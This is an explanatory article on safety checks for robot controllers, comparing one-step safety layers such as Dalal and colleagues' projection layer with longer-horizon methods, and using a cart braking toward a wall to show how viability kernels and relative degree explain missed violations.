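# One-step safety checks and longer planning horizons in robot control

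## Robots, physical limits and safety checks

A robot's controller is a program that uses sensor readings of the robot's body and surroundings to command its motors. Whether engineers write it by hand or train it on data, a controller can command a motion that drives a joint past the end of its range or the whole robot into a wall. One common protection is a safety check, a separate piece of software that predicts where a command will take the robot and changes the command if the predicted motion breaks a limit. Some checks predict a single control step, often a fraction of a second, while others plan over many steps, which takes more computation. How far ahead a check needs to look depends largely on the robot's speed, the strength of its motors and the shape of the limit.

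### The control loop

A computer-controlled robot repeats the same cycle many times a second. Sensors measure its state, the quantities needed to predict what it will do next under a given action. For an arm, these are the angle and turning speed of each joint; for a wheeled robot, they are position, heading and speed. A rule called the policy then chooses an action based on the state. If the robot has a safety filter, the filter either passes the action through unchanged or alters it. The motors carry out the resulting action, the robot moves, and the sensors measure its new state. The time between successive actions is the control period.

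Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write the cycle as

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k)),

where k counts control periods, x is the state, u the action and w a disturbance, such as a push or some friction missing from the model. The function f stands for the robot's dynamics. A safety check needs f, or an approximation to it, in order to predict anything. One step of prediction applies f once, and so covers one control period.

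The length of one step varies a good deal between controllers. Among the systems that Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) review in *Physical AI*, a learned walking policy for a four-legged robot sends new joint positions 100 times a second, while a controller that rotates two balls in a robot hand chooses actions 10 times a second. Looking one step ahead therefore means looking a hundredth of a second ahead for the first and a tenth for the second. The hand also has a faster position controller underneath, which runs 1,000 times a second and moves the fingers towards the latest target. Such layering is common, so the length of one step also depends on which layer the check belongs to.

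### Limits on state and limits on action

A constraint is a condition that the robot's motion must meet. State constraints limit where the robot is and how it moves. For example, a joint angle must stay within its range, and the robot must keep some minimum distance from an obstacle. Action constraints limit what the controller may command. The most important are actuator limits, which are the largest force, torque or acceleration that the motors can deliver.

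*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a small car on a race track as its example. The car must stay inside the track boundary, keep its speed between 0.1 and 1.5 m/s and turn no faster than 60 degrees a second. Its acceleration lies between -1 and +1 m/s². The states that meet the state constraints form the constraint set, and all others form the failure set.

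Physics enforces actuator limits, so a controller that requests more torque than a motor can produce gets only the maximum. Physics does not enforce a state constraint, such as avoiding a collision, in this way. The constraint holds only if earlier actions led to a state that satisfies it, and actuator limits restrict which states those actions can reach.

Researchers also mean different things by "satisfying" a constraint. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven versions, and two of them matter most here. In the strict version a cost c, which measures how unsafe a step is, must stay below a threshold at every step, with probability one. In the looser version only the expected sum of the costs over a whole run must stay below a budget d:

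E[c(0) + c(1) + … + c(H)] ≤ d,

where H is the last step of the run. Suppose that c equals 1 when a robot hits a wall, that the hit ends the run, and that d is 0.1. A policy that crashes in one run out of ten then complies with the budget. Wachi and colleagues give an inequality that connects the two ideas: the probability of at least one violation in a run cannot exceed the expected number of violations. A budget of 0.1 on that number therefore does cap the share of bad runs at a tenth, but only a budget of zero excludes them. For a vehicle near a wall or an arm near its joint stops, the strict version is the natural one, and it is the version that one-step checks and longer-horizon filters set out to enforce.

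Designers can also compromise by using a soft constraint. As Schoellig and colleagues describe it, the designer adds a slack variable, which sets how far the robot may overstep a limit, and penalizes values above zero. The controller can then still find an action when none satisfies every limit. Some robotics papers instead use "slack" to mean a margin, the distance by which the designer tightens a limit in advance.

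### Velocity commands, force commands and inertia

An action may be a target position, a velocity, a torque or something more complex, and the type of action affects how much one action can achieve. In first-order control, the action sets the velocity. If p is the position of a robot on a line and u is the commanded velocity, the position 0.1 s later is p + 0.1u. A command of zero stops the robot immediately, regardless of its previous velocity.

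In second-order control, the action sets the force and hence the acceleration. A command of zero leaves the robot coasting at its current speed, and stopping takes time. Velocity is therefore part of the state and depends on the robot's earlier actions. Even at its acceleration limit, the race car above needs 1.4 seconds to slow from its highest permitted speed to its lowest.

In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018), Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues built two simulated test domains that differ in whether the policy controls velocity or force. In the Ball domain, the policy sets the velocity of a ball that has to follow a moving target inside a bounded region. In the Spaceship domain, it sets the thrust of two engines and has to bring a ship to a target without touching the walls. The paper groups robotic arms with the spaceship because an arm's motors exert forces on a body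 that has mass. *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026) makes the same comparison with a single object approaching a wall, first with velocity as the input and then with acceleration.

*Decentralized Probabilistic Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance Using Buffered Uncertainty-Aware Voronoi Cells* (2022) gives each robot in a team its own cell of space and a simple rule for staying inside it. The rule keeps robots that control their velocity directly within their cells. Because of inertia, robots with limited acceleration may be unable to stay inside once they come close to the edge, so the method gives them an extra buffer in which to brake.

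Every real robot has mass, so first-order control is an approximation. The approximation is good when a fast inner controller brings the body to the commanded velocity well within one control period. It fails when the command requires a larger change of speed than the motors can produce in that time, as when a heavy arm in full swing must stop suddenly. According to Gao and colleagues, the lower-level controller handles the dynamics when the policy outputs position commands, but the policy itself must keep the motion stable when it outputs torque commands.

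### The safety filter

A safety filter sits between a robot's policy and its motors, passing safe actions through and changing unsafe ones as little as possible. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial for control engineers, places it between the primary controller and the "plant", the field's word for the machine under control. Much of the filter's appeal is that it works regardless of how the policy produced an action, because a large neural network is hard to verify and a filter may be small enough to analyse.

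Wang and colleagues divide a filter into a monitor, which decides whether the proposed action preserves safety, a fallback policy, which can keep the robot safe by itself, and an intervention scheme, which determines what happens when the monitor rejects an action. The simplest scheme switches to the fallback. It leaves the policy alone for as long as possible, but if the policy keeps steering towards the limit the robot may jerk back and forth between the two. The alternative is to look for the nearest acceptable action. With u_policy for the action that the policy proposes, the filter solves

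minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² over all u that pass the safety condition

and sends the solution to the motors. When u_policy itself passes, the solution is u_policy and nothing changes.

A one-step check is a safety filter that tests only whether the next predicted state satisfies the constraints. It takes little computation and is sufficient for some robots, but a state can satisfy every constraint and still make a later violation unavoidable.

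Similar filters are now used with very large learned policies. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) covers vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot motions, and places a filter after the model at every time step. It also describes how the filter's corrections can push the robot into situations absent from the model's training demonstrations, where its actions become unreliable and the task fails. This is one reason to want filters that intervene no more than safety requires.

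### Why learning raises the question

Hand-written controllers can break limits too, but an engineer can often predict what they will do. In reinforcement learning, a policy improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. It starts by acting more or less at random, so an engineer cannot predict its early actions.

Dalal and colleagues argue against relying on reward penalties to prevent dangerous behaviour, because the learner has to violate the constraints often enough for the penalty to affect its estimates of earlier actions. They also tested this approach in simulation by penalising the policy whenever it came within a set distance of a boundary. They tried six distances from 0.08 to 0.23 (the Ball region is 1 unit wide) and repeated each training run from ten random starts. Because the penalty zone began before the boundary, the learner could in principle learn to avoid the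 boundary before any collision. At every distance, a significant share of the test episodes still ended in a violation. The best distance varied between tasks with no visible pattern, and in the Spaceship domain the penalty made the returns worse.

Those runs used a single learning algorithm and one size of penalty per domain, and a better-tuned penalty might well have reduced the count. Even so, the policy would start out not knowing what the penalty zone means. A crash in a simulator only requires a restart, but on hardware, as Gao and colleagues note, unsafe exploration can damage objects or the robot itself before the policy becomes reliable. A safety filter is attractive here because it can act from the first trial, provided somebody has already built or learned a model good enough for its predictions.

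### A cart and a wall

A robot cart moving along a straight line is enough to show how the different checks behave. The cart has position p in metres and velocity v in metres per second, and its action is an acceleration a. The control period is 0.1 s, and the acceleration stays constant within each period. Control engineers call this system a double integrator because integrating the acceleration twice over time gives the position.

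The equations come from school mechanics. After a time t at constant acceleration the position is p + tv + (t²/2)a and the velocity is v + ta. With t = 0.1 this gives

next position = p + 0.1v + 0.005a

next velocity = v + 0.1a

Research papers use similar systems as test cases. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) uses a 1 kg point mass with a force of at most 1 newton and the same period of 0.1 s. *pycvxset* (2024), which presents a software package for computing with sets of states, describes the double integrator as a model of a mobile robot that moves along a line and must keep its position and velocity within bounds at all times.

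The cart must satisfy p ≤ 1 at every step because there is a wall at p = 1, and its actuator limits a to between -2 and +2 m/s². Its policy does not take the wall into account and is designed to keep the cart moving towards it at 1 m/s. At that speed the policy outputs a = 0, and if something slows the cart down, it outputs a positive acceleration to return to 1 m/s. The example initially assumes exact measurements, equations that describe the cart perfectly and computation that takes no time, none of which holds for real robots.

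The coefficients give a sense of the cart's inertia. At 1 m/s, the cart travels 10 cm in one control period. Full braking or acceleration during that period changes this distance by only 1 cm and the cart's velocity by 0.2 m/s.

A check on the cart can apply the two equations once, or repeatedly, using each predicted state and a further action to predict the next state. The prediction horizon, N, is the number of control steps over which the check predicts and tests future states. Each step lasts 0.1 s, so a horizon of N = 10 covers 1 s. Model predictive control (MPC) optimises a sequence of actions over such a horizon, subject to the constraints at the predicted steps. It applies only the first action, then measures the state and plans again at the next step.

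## How a one-step safety layer works

In 2018, Dalal and colleagues designed a safety layer, a compact one-step check for learned policies that several later papers reuse or compare with their own methods. It is called a layer because the correction is the last layer, added on top of the policy's neural network.

The layer uses safety signals, which are measured quantities (such as a joint angle or the temperature in a data centre) that must stay below a limit. If a robot must avoid a wall, the signal can be the robot's position along the line towards the wall. In the formulas below, s is the current state, s' the next state, a the action, c the safety signal and C its limit.

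### Learning the effect of an action

The layer needs to know how the next value of the signal depends on the action. An engineer could supply the equations, but Dalal and colleagues learn the relation from data, and they learn it only for the safety signals rather than for the robot's whole motion. Their model is

c(s') ≈ c(s) + g(s)·a.

Here g(s) is a list of sensitivities, one for each component of the action. If the action has two components, g·a is g₁a₁ + g₂a₂. A small neural network with ten hidden units calculates g from the state. The prediction is therefore linear in the action, with a slope that can vary by state.

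The training data come from 1,000 episodes per task, in which the simulated robot starts at a random place and takes random actions until it runs out of time or breaks a limit. At each step the model predicts the next value of the signal, and training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between prediction and measurement. The model then stays fixed while the policy learns, because further training brought no benefit.

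Dalal and colleagues chose this kind of data with industrial plants in mind. A plant's logs usually record decisions made by human operators or complicated software, following rules that nobody can write down. Methods that estimate a policy's long-run effects from old data require those rules, but a one-step model requires only a state, an action and the state that followed. The random episodes do violate the limits, so the aim of zero violations applies only after the model has been trained. On a real plant, a conservative backup controller would have to take over near the limit and end the episode.

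The variety of the data mattered more than the accuracy of the fit. When each episode repeated one random action throughout, the model's predictions became more accurate, but the safety layer that used them performed worse.

### The smallest correction

The layer then solves the nearest-action problem of a safety filter, with limits on the predicted signals as the safety condition:

minimise ½‖a − a_policy‖² subject to cᵢ(s) + gᵢ(s)·a ≤ Cᵢ for every constraint i.

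This is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a squared objective and linear constraints. Such problems normally call for an iterative solver. If only one constraint requires a correction, though, the solution is a formula:

λ = max(0, (c + g·a_policy − C) / (g·g))

a_safe = a_policy − λg.

The numerator is the amount by which the predicted signal would exceed its limit. If the prediction is within the limit, the numerator is zero or negative, the multiplier λ is zero, and the proposed action passes unchanged. Otherwise, the formula moves the action in the direction opposite to g, which lowers the predicted signal most for a given size of change.

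Suppose the signal is 0.90, the limit is 1.0, the sensitivities are g = (0.1, 0.05), and the policy proposes the action (2, 1). This action would raise the signal by 0.1 × 2 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.25, to a predicted 1.15, which exceeds the limit by 0.15. Since g·g = 0.01 + 0.0025 = 0.0125, the multiplier is 0.15 / 0.0125 = 12. The layer therefore subtracts 12 × (0.1, 0.05) = (1.2, 0.6) from the proposed action, leaving (0.8, 0.4). The predicted signal is then 0.90 + 0.08 + 0.02 = 1.0, exactly the limit. Reducing only the first component, to give (0.5, 1), would also bring the prediction to 1.0, but it would move the action a distance of 1.5, compared with about 1.34 for the formula's correction.

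The calculation takes a few multiplications and three lines of code. Dalal and colleagues first tried a more flexible network that took the state and action together and could represent curved relations. It corrected unsafe actions but required a numerical search at every control step. The search was slow and sensitive to its settings, and it could end in a local optimum. The straight-line model is somewhat less accurate, but it can be solved exactly with very little computation.

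The program does not include actuator limits, so when the signal responds weakly to the action, the formula can return an action far beyond what the motors can deliver. For example, with g = (0.01, 0.005) and a signal already at 1.05, the same proposal (2, 1) gives a multiplier of 600 and a "safe" action of (−4, −2). If the robot's actions cannot go below −2, the signal will stay above the limit.

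### One constraint at a time

The formula is exact only when at most one constraint is active (has a positive multiplier in the solution). Dalal and colleagues argue that this assumption is reasonable for a robot among obstacles, because usually only one obstacle is closest. With several walls, their method calculates a multiplier for each and applies only the correction with the largest multiplier.

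This can go wrong in a corner. Suppose a robot moves in two directions, with a wall at 1.0 in each, and each component of the action affects only its own direction, with a sensitivity of 0.1. The robot is at 0.95 in both directions, and the policy proposes the action (2, 1). The predicted positions are 1.15 and 1.05, so both walls require a correction, with multipliers of 15 and 5. The formula applies only the first correction and returns (0.5, 1), which leaves the predicted position in the second direction at 1.05, past the wall. A full solver would return (0.5, 0.5), which respects both limits.

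Corners caused no trouble in the simulations. The robot can correct its action again at the next step, and a safety margin leaves some room for error if the first correction is too small. Dalal and colleagues also suggest replacing the separate signals for two walls with the distance to the nearer wall, and report similar results from a rough trial on their simplest task. The assumption that only one constraint is active at a time is harder to defend for a robot arm, which may approach several joint limits and an obstacle together.

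### The Ball and Spaceship experiments

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four tasks, two in the Ball domain and two in the Spaceship domain. In Ball, the agent controls the velocity of a ball that moves along a line (Ball-1D) or inside a cube (Ball-3D), and the target jumps to a new place every two seconds. In Spaceship, the agent controls the thrust of a ship in a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena, and it earns a reward only when the ship reaches its target. Touching a boundary ends the episode in all four tasks.

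The layer used limits slightly inside the real ones. The ball's region runs from 0 to 1 in each direction, but the layer began correcting at 0.1 and 0.9. The spaceship's corridor was 1 unit wide, and the margin there was 0.05. The policy learned with DDPG, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for continuous actions. Each combination of task and method ran from ten random starts.

With the safety layer, no run on any task violated a constraint. The plotted counts come from a test episode after each training episode, but according to the paper there were no violations during training either. Many episodes ended at a boundary with plain DDPG, and also with DDPG using the best of the penalty zones described earlier. The layer also sped up learning. In the two Spaceship tasks, only DDPG with the layer learned a good policy, because without it the ship kept hitting a wall and restarting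 before it had found the target.

Dalal and colleagues argue that a safety layer can look only one step ahead in physical systems such as cooling plants, vehicles and robot arms. In these systems, they say, changing the action in one or a few steps is enough to keep a signal within bounds, and a reasonable margin compensates for inertia. They concede that in general an action can have long-term effects that no later correction can undo.

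The results support this for slow enough motion in a small, fixed space. The simulator applied damping in both domains, so a coasting ship slowed down even without using its engines. Each domain had only one margin, so the results don't show how close the ship came to needing a larger one. The experiments did not include real hardware, moving obstacles, errors in the measured position, a heavier ship or weaker engines. A robot that moves faster relative to the force of its motors needs more room to stop, and the lack of violations in these experiments can't be used to estimate how much more.

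### The missing drift term

The linear model has no term for drift, the part of the motion that happens without any action. This fault is unrelated to the number of steps the model covers. When a = 0, the formula c(s') ≈ c(s) + g(s)·a becomes c(s') ≈ c(s), so the model always predicts no change in c. That is nearly right for the velocity-controlled ball, but a ship keeps moving with its engines off.

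On the cart, the signal is the position p, and its true change over one control period is 0.1v + 0.005a. The network receives the velocity as part of the state, so one might hope that it learns to make up for the missing 0.1v. It can only multiply the action, however. For random actions that average zero, the slope with the smallest squared error is

average of (0.1v + 0.005a)a / average of a² = 0.005,

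because the product of 0.1v and a averages out to nothing. The model learns the effect of the action correctly and leaves the drift as an unexplained error. At 1 m/s that error is ten times the effect of the strongest action.

Suppose the cart is at 0.905 m, moving at 1 m/s, and the policy proposes a = 0. The model without drift predicts 0.905 m, so the safety layer allows the action. The cart arrives at 1.005 m, 5 mm beyond the wall. With an exact one-step model, the layer would have predicted this and required a = −1, which brings the cart to 1.000 m. The cart would still cross the wall in the next period because it arrives at 0.9 m/s, but that failure comes from the short horizon.

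A second network output, d(s), can fix this by predicting how much the signal changes when the action is zero. The model becomes c(s) + d(s) + g(s)·a, which is still linear in the action, so the closed-form correction still holds with c + d in place of c.

The spaceship probably avoided the walls mainly because of the margin. With a tightened limit of L, the cart's version of the layer permits any acceleration up to (L − p)/0.005. Whatever the cart's speed, the layer allows every action the motors can deliver when the cart is more than 1 cm before L, and commands full braking when it is 1 cm past L. The layer thus turns the margin into a buffer zone along the wall, where the engines push the ship back. This works as long as the ship enters the zone slowly enough to stop within it.

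The missing term may also explain why repeating one action throughout an episode improved the fit but made the safety layer perform worse. A ship that starts from rest and fires the same thrust throughout always moves in the direction of that thrust. The network can then include the drift in g(s)·a and predict such data well, but its predictions fail when a policy brakes. Dalal and colleagues themselves attribute the difference to how much exploration the data contain.

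### Hand-written constraints in OptLayer

Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017), in *OptLayer*, had already placed this type of correction on top of a neural network. They also look for the nearest safe action, but they write the constraints by hand from the robot's mechanics and solve the full quadratic program, so any number of constraints can be active at once. The solver usually needs about five iterations, and they fix the number at ten. The layer adds 4 ms to a 60 ms training step.

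Their robot is a UR5, an industrial arm with six joints, and an action is the change in joint angles over one period. The position constraint requires the current angle plus the change to stay within the joint's range. For the torque constraint, the layer uses the current velocity to estimate the acceleration that the change requires, then puts that estimate into the arm's equations of motion. If a joint is turning at 1 radian per second and the command is to hold its current angle, the joint must decelerate at 10 radians per second squared over a period of 0.1 s, and the constraint rules out the command if the motor is too weak. Near a joint stop, staying within the position limit may require stopping the joint faster than the torque limit allows, and the program then has no solution.

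The collision constraint limits how fast the arm may approach an object. It applies once the arm is within a chosen influence distance of the object. The permitted approach speed then falls in proportion to the remaining distance until it reaches zero at a smaller security distance. If the arm gets any closer, it has to move away. The constraint still covers only the next step, but it makes the arm slow down early.

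In simulation, the layer enforced 36 joint constraints and 20 collision constraints while the arm learned to reach a target near an obstacle. The arm had no collisions with the layer, but without it the arm kept colliding over 7,000 episodes, although it learned to reach the target. Pham and colleagues then trained a real arm on a simpler version of the task for six hours, with a cake as the obstacle, and the arm never touched the cake. The arm, a UR5, was a favourable case because it accepts position commands and its own controller handles the dynamics. Pham and colleagues name inaccurate models and vision errors as the main remaining difficulties.

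They also found that the policy never learned to reach the target when they trained it only on the corrected actions. It learned fastest when they trained it on both the corrected actions and its own proposals, which were penalized for each predicted violation. That version reached a given reward in 3,250 episodes, compared with 5,350 without a safety layer.

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, analyse one cause of such difficulties, which they call action aliasing. In the worked example above, the safety layer corrects both (2, 1) and (4, 2) to (0.8, 0.4). Both proposals therefore lead to the same motion and reward, and the policy gets no signal that (4, 2) was further from safety. This problem is worse when training passes gradients through the correction than when it treats the layer as part of the robot's environment. A penalty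 that grows with the size of the correction restores the missing signal. Markgraf and colleagues found that either arrangement can perform well with suitable remedies of this kind.

### Later tests of projection layers

Independent tests have mostly found that the safety layer reduces violations without eliminating them. The survey *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) reports a comparison with PPO, another common learning algorithm, on a task that ends at the first violation. The layer produced fewer violations than plain PPO or PPO with a penalty for nearing the limits, and it learned as quickly. It needed careful tuning, especially of the margin.

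*safe-control-gym* (2021), a set of simulated benchmarks, tested a PPO policy with a safety layer against two methods that start from an approximate model of the robot. One was model predictive control with a learned correction to its model. The other was a control barrier function, which limits how quickly the robot may approach the edge of a safe set. After training, all three satisfied the constraints about equally well, but the policy with the safety layer needed far more training examples. In a further test, a simulated quadrotor had to follow a path that lay partly outside its permitted region. The policy with the layer had trouble both following the path and fully respecting the limits.

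*Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar, 2025) comes closest to repeating the original experiments. It tests five learning methods with the same linear model on the same four tasks, using ten random starts for each method. In Ball-1D, no training episodes ended in a violation. In the other tasks, the share of episodes ending in a violation ranged across methods from 0 to 23% in Ball-3D, 12 to 90% in the corridor and 11 to 92% in the arena. For DDPG with a projection and a penalty, the method most like the original, 54% of corridor episodes ended in a violation, though this varied very widely between runs.

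These figures do not contradict the zero violations reported in 2018, because the learning methods differ, and Brahmanage and colleagues describe the ball's safe region as the full range from 0 to 1 and mention no margin. Still, the thrust-controlled tasks went much worse than the velocity-controlled ones, which is consistent with the missing drift term. The figures also suggest that the original result depended heavily on the margin.

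Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) judged the layer more harshly in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*. They compared it with four other safety methods, including their own Unrolling Safety Layer (USL), on six simulated tasks. The table gives the average percentage of steps that broke a constraint once training had settled.

| Task | No safety method | Safety layer | USL |
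|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot under a speed limit | 95.34 | 12.73 | 0.63 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 12.89 | 6.98 | 0.00 |
| Quadrotor on a circular path | 48.40 | 18.79 | 0.17 |
| Point mass among hazards | 5.41 | 5.17 | 1.49 |
| Arm pushing a cube past another | 12.56 | 6.28 | 0.17 |
| Driving in traffic | 3.81 | 2.59 | 0.85 |

Zhang and colleagues blame the safety layer's results on errors in the linear approximation and on a one-step correction that is too short-sighted for future risks. The test cannot separate these explanations, because it used a signal that the layer was not designed for. This cost signal was 1 for an unsafe step and 0 for any other, so it had the same value a metre from an obstacle as a centimetre from it. A linear model can extrapolate from a distance, which changes gradually, but not from a cost that jumps from 0 to 1 at the moment of violation.

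USL replaces the next value of the signal with an estimate of all future costs, in which later costs count for less. A neural network learns this estimate from experience. During training, the policy is penalized whenever the estimate for its action exceeds a threshold. During operation, if the estimate is still too high, USL changes the action in up to 20 small steps that each lower the estimate. USL took 2.5 ms to choose an action on a desktop computer, compared with 0.8 ms for the safety layer and 0.5 ms with no safety method. On some tasks, safety also reduced reward. Among the hazards, USL earned less than half the return of the safety layer.

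A further experiment with each stage alone suggests that short-sightedness is only part of the explanation. Like the safety layer, the second stage corrects an action after the policy has proposed it, but it uses an estimate that covers many steps. On the quadrotor task, the second stage alone reduced violations from 24.2% of steps to 0.62%. On the speed-limit task, it left them at 38.87%, well above the safety layer's 12.73%, despite looking further ahead. The rate fell to 0.63% only when the second stage was combined with the trained policy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the unconstrained policy's actions on this task were too far from safe ones for small corrections to fix.

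USL lost its lead in *GUARD* (2023), a later benchmark with more robots and tasks. It earned good rewards there, but its safety was mediocre, and it struggled when the robot had to chase a moving target. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) still uses a closed-form projection to correct the actions of a simulated four-legged robot, but replaces the one-step prediction inside it with an estimate of failure over several steps.

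## Why a one-step check can miss a coming violation

The safety layer was tested with a linear model, a missing drift term and a one-step horizon, so the tests did not separate the effects of these faults. The cart example isolates the horizon. With a one-step check, the cart hits the wall even if the check uses the exact equations of motion, has error-free measurements of position and velocity, and finds the nearest acceptable action whenever there is one.

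### The cart runs out of room

A body that brakes from speed v with a constant deceleration b takes v/b seconds to stop. Its average speed during that time is v/2, so it travels

stopping distance = v² / (2b).

At 1 m/s, with its strongest braking of 2 m/s², the cart needs 0.25 m to stop, so it must start braking by p = 0.75 to stop at the wall. The table shows the cart coasting towards the wall at 1 m/s.

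| Position now (m) | Next position if it coasts (m) | One-step check | Stopping point if it brakes fully from now (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.70 | passes | 0.85 |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | passes | 0.95 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | passes | 1.05 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | passes | 1.15 |
| 1.00 | 1.10 | fails | 1.25 |

The check makes its decisive mistake at 0.70 m, where it allows the cart to coast because the predicted position, 0.80 m, is short of the wall. The cart could still stop in time if it braked at 0.70 m, but from 0.80 m no sequence of actions can stop it before the wall. The check allows coasting twice more, the second time because a predicted position of exactly 1.00 m satisfies p ≤ 1, and first rejects it when the cart is already at the wall. By then an acceptable action would have to satisfy 1.00 + 0.1 + 0.005a ≤ 1, which requires a deceleration of at least 20 m/s², ten times what the motors can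 deliver. If the limit were only a line on the floor, full braking would take the cart through 1.09, 1.16, 1.21 and 1.24 m to a stop at 1.25 m, 25 cm past the limit, but if it is a real wall, the cart hits it at 1 m/s.

The cart's starting point makes little difference. If a measured position falls between 0.90 and 0.91 m, as in the earlier example at 0.905 m, the check requires some braking. But the cart can lose at most 0.2 m/s in the one period left, so it still reaches the wall at 0.8 m/s or more.

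Running the check more often makes the problem slightly worse. With a control period of 0.01 s, the cart travels 1 cm per step, so the check first detects a coming violation about 1 cm from the wall. The cart then reaches the wall at 0.98 m/s or more. A shorter period gives the controller more chances to react, but it also reduces how far ahead a one-step check predicts.

The gap between the distance covered in one step and the stopping distance widens with speed, because the first grows in proportion to speed and the second grows with its square. At 0.5 m/s the cart covers 5 cm per period and needs 6.25 cm to stop. At 2 m/s it covers 20 cm and needs 1 m. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h towards a large wall 2 m away. The vehicle would reach the wall in about 0.07 s, so its next position would still pass a one-step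 check with a period of 0.05 s.

### A safe action with no safe successor

The cart fails because its motors are too weak for its speed, but stronger motors don't always solve the problem. A small algebraic example from *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization* (Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues, 2017) shows this. Lu and colleagues wanted to learn a model of a data centre's cooling system without letting it overheat. Dalal and colleagues count cooling plants among the systems for which one step of prediction is enough.

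The state x in the example has two entries, and the first must not exceed 1. The state changes according to

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k),

where the matrix A has the rows (1/2, 1) and (0, 0), and B has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). Written out for each entry, this is

next x₁ = ½x₁ + x₂

next x₂ = u₁.

At each step, the limited quantity x₁ halves and the previous value of x₂ is added to it. The action enters x₂ first, so it reaches x₁ one step later. The second entry of the action, u₂, has no effect.

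The system starts at (1/2, 0), and the controller chooses the action (1, 0). The next state is (1/4, 1). Its first entry is lower than before and far below the limit of 1, so a one-step check passes the action. One step later the state is (9/8, u₁), where u₁ is the new action. The first entry, ½ × ¼ + 1 = 9/8, is above the limit and does not depend on u₁, so every possible second action leads to a violation. (The paper prints the second entry of this last state as 1 + u₁, a slip that does not affect the result.)

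Lu and colleagues give the controller the exact A and B and leave out all noise, so a better model would not help. A stronger actuator would not help either, because the example puts no bound on the action. The controller could have avoided the violation only by acting one step earlier. Its first action, u₁, makes x₁ equal to 1/8 + u₁ two steps later, so it needed to keep u₁ to 7/8 or less. If the controller sets every later action to zero, x₁ falls to 9/16 on the step after the violation and then keeps halving.

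The matrices were invented to prove that an action can pass a one-step check and still leave no safe action at the next step, so they don't indicate how often this happens in real cooling systems. To address the problem, Lu and colleagues tested whole trajectories. They looked for a range of actions around a known safe one that the controller could apply in any order without breaking a limit.

### The viability kernel and inevitable collisions

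The one-step check cannot distinguish states from which the cart can keep satisfying its constraint from those that make a later violation unavoidable. At 1 m/s, the cart satisfies the constraint at both 0.60 m and 0.90 m, and can continue to do so from 0.60 m, but from 0.90 m it will break the constraint whatever it does.

Control theorists draw the distinction with control-invariant sets. A set of states is control-invariant if, from each state in it, some allowed action keeps the robot in the set. For example, the states in which the cart stands still in front of the wall form a control-invariant set, because zero acceleration keeps the cart still. That set is safe but of little use to a cart that has to move. The union of two control-invariant sets is also control-invariant, so there is a largest such set within the constraints, called the viability kernel. It contains every state from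 which the robot can satisfy its constraints forever.

For the cart, the stopping distance gives the kernel directly. A cart moving towards the wall must have at least v²/(2b) of room, so

v ≤ √(2b(1 − p)) = 2√(1 − p).

The highest speed from which the cart can still stop is 1 m/s at 0.75 m, about 0.63 m/s at 0.90 m and 0.2 m/s at 0.99 m. A cart exactly at the highest speed must brake fully until it comes to rest at the wall. A cart moving away from the wall is in the kernel at any speed.

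When the constraint is to avoid collisions, roboticists call the states outside the kernel inevitable collision states. Fraichard and Asama (2003), in *Inevitable collision states*, define them as states from which the robot eventually hits a fixed or moving obstacle whatever trajectory it follows. In the journal version a year later, they applied the definition to a robot that has only partial knowledge of its surroundings and may meet an unexpected obstacle.

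The idea of an inevitable collision state is older than the term. In *Avoiding Inevitable Collision States*, Bekris traces it to "obstacle shadows" in a 1985 paper by Reif and Sharir and to "regions of inevitable collision" in a 2001 paper by LaValle and Kuffner. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* later used viability theory to compute such states.

The kernel is easy to compute for one cart but very hard for most robots. A state is an inevitable collision state only if every possible plan of unlimited duration fails, and Bekris points out that nobody can test them all. LaValle writes that planners generally test only for actual collisions, because there is no practical way to determine accurately which states make a collision inevitable. The usual compromise is to test a few simple manoeuvres, such as full braking. If any of them avoids all obstacles forever, the state is safe. Otherwise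 the robot treats it as unsafe, although an untested manoeuvre might have worked. When the obstacles are fixed, testing braking alone is often good enough.

### Actions that take effect too late

The one-step check fails in Lu and colleagues' example because the action takes two steps to affect the limited quantity. Control engineers call this number of steps the relative degree. When the relative degree is two, a one-step check cannot prevent a violation, because the next value of the limited quantity is already determined when the check runs.

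Whether the cart has this problem depends on how an engineer writes its equations. The simplest way to turn continuous motion into steps is to assume that the cart keeps its current velocity throughout the period:

next position = p + 0.1v

next velocity = v + 0.1a.

The acceleration no longer appears in the first equation, so the relative degree is two. At 1 m/s, a one-step check built on these equations accepts every action up to p = 0.90 and rejects every action beyond that point. Dalal and colleagues' formula would be undefined, because it divides by g·g and the sensitivity g would be zero.

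The exact equation contains the extra term 0.005a, which brings the relative degree down to one. This makes little difference in practice, because the strongest braking changes the next position by only 1 cm and the cart needs 25 cm. The term also shrinks with the square of the control period, so at 0.01 s, full braking changes the next position by only 0.1 mm. A relative degree of one therefore means only that an action has some effect on the next step, and that effect may be too small to prevent a violation.

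Motors also add a lag, because force takes time to build up. *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints* (2020) deals with arms that have limits on both acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. A joint breaks its position limit if it is still moving when it gets there, so the method looks for the highest acceleration at the next step that still lets the joint stop at the limit while braking within the jerk limit. If the cart's acceleration could change by at most 10 m/s³, it would need 0.2 s to go from coasting to full braking, and its stopping distance from 1 m/s would grow from 25 cm to about 35 cm.

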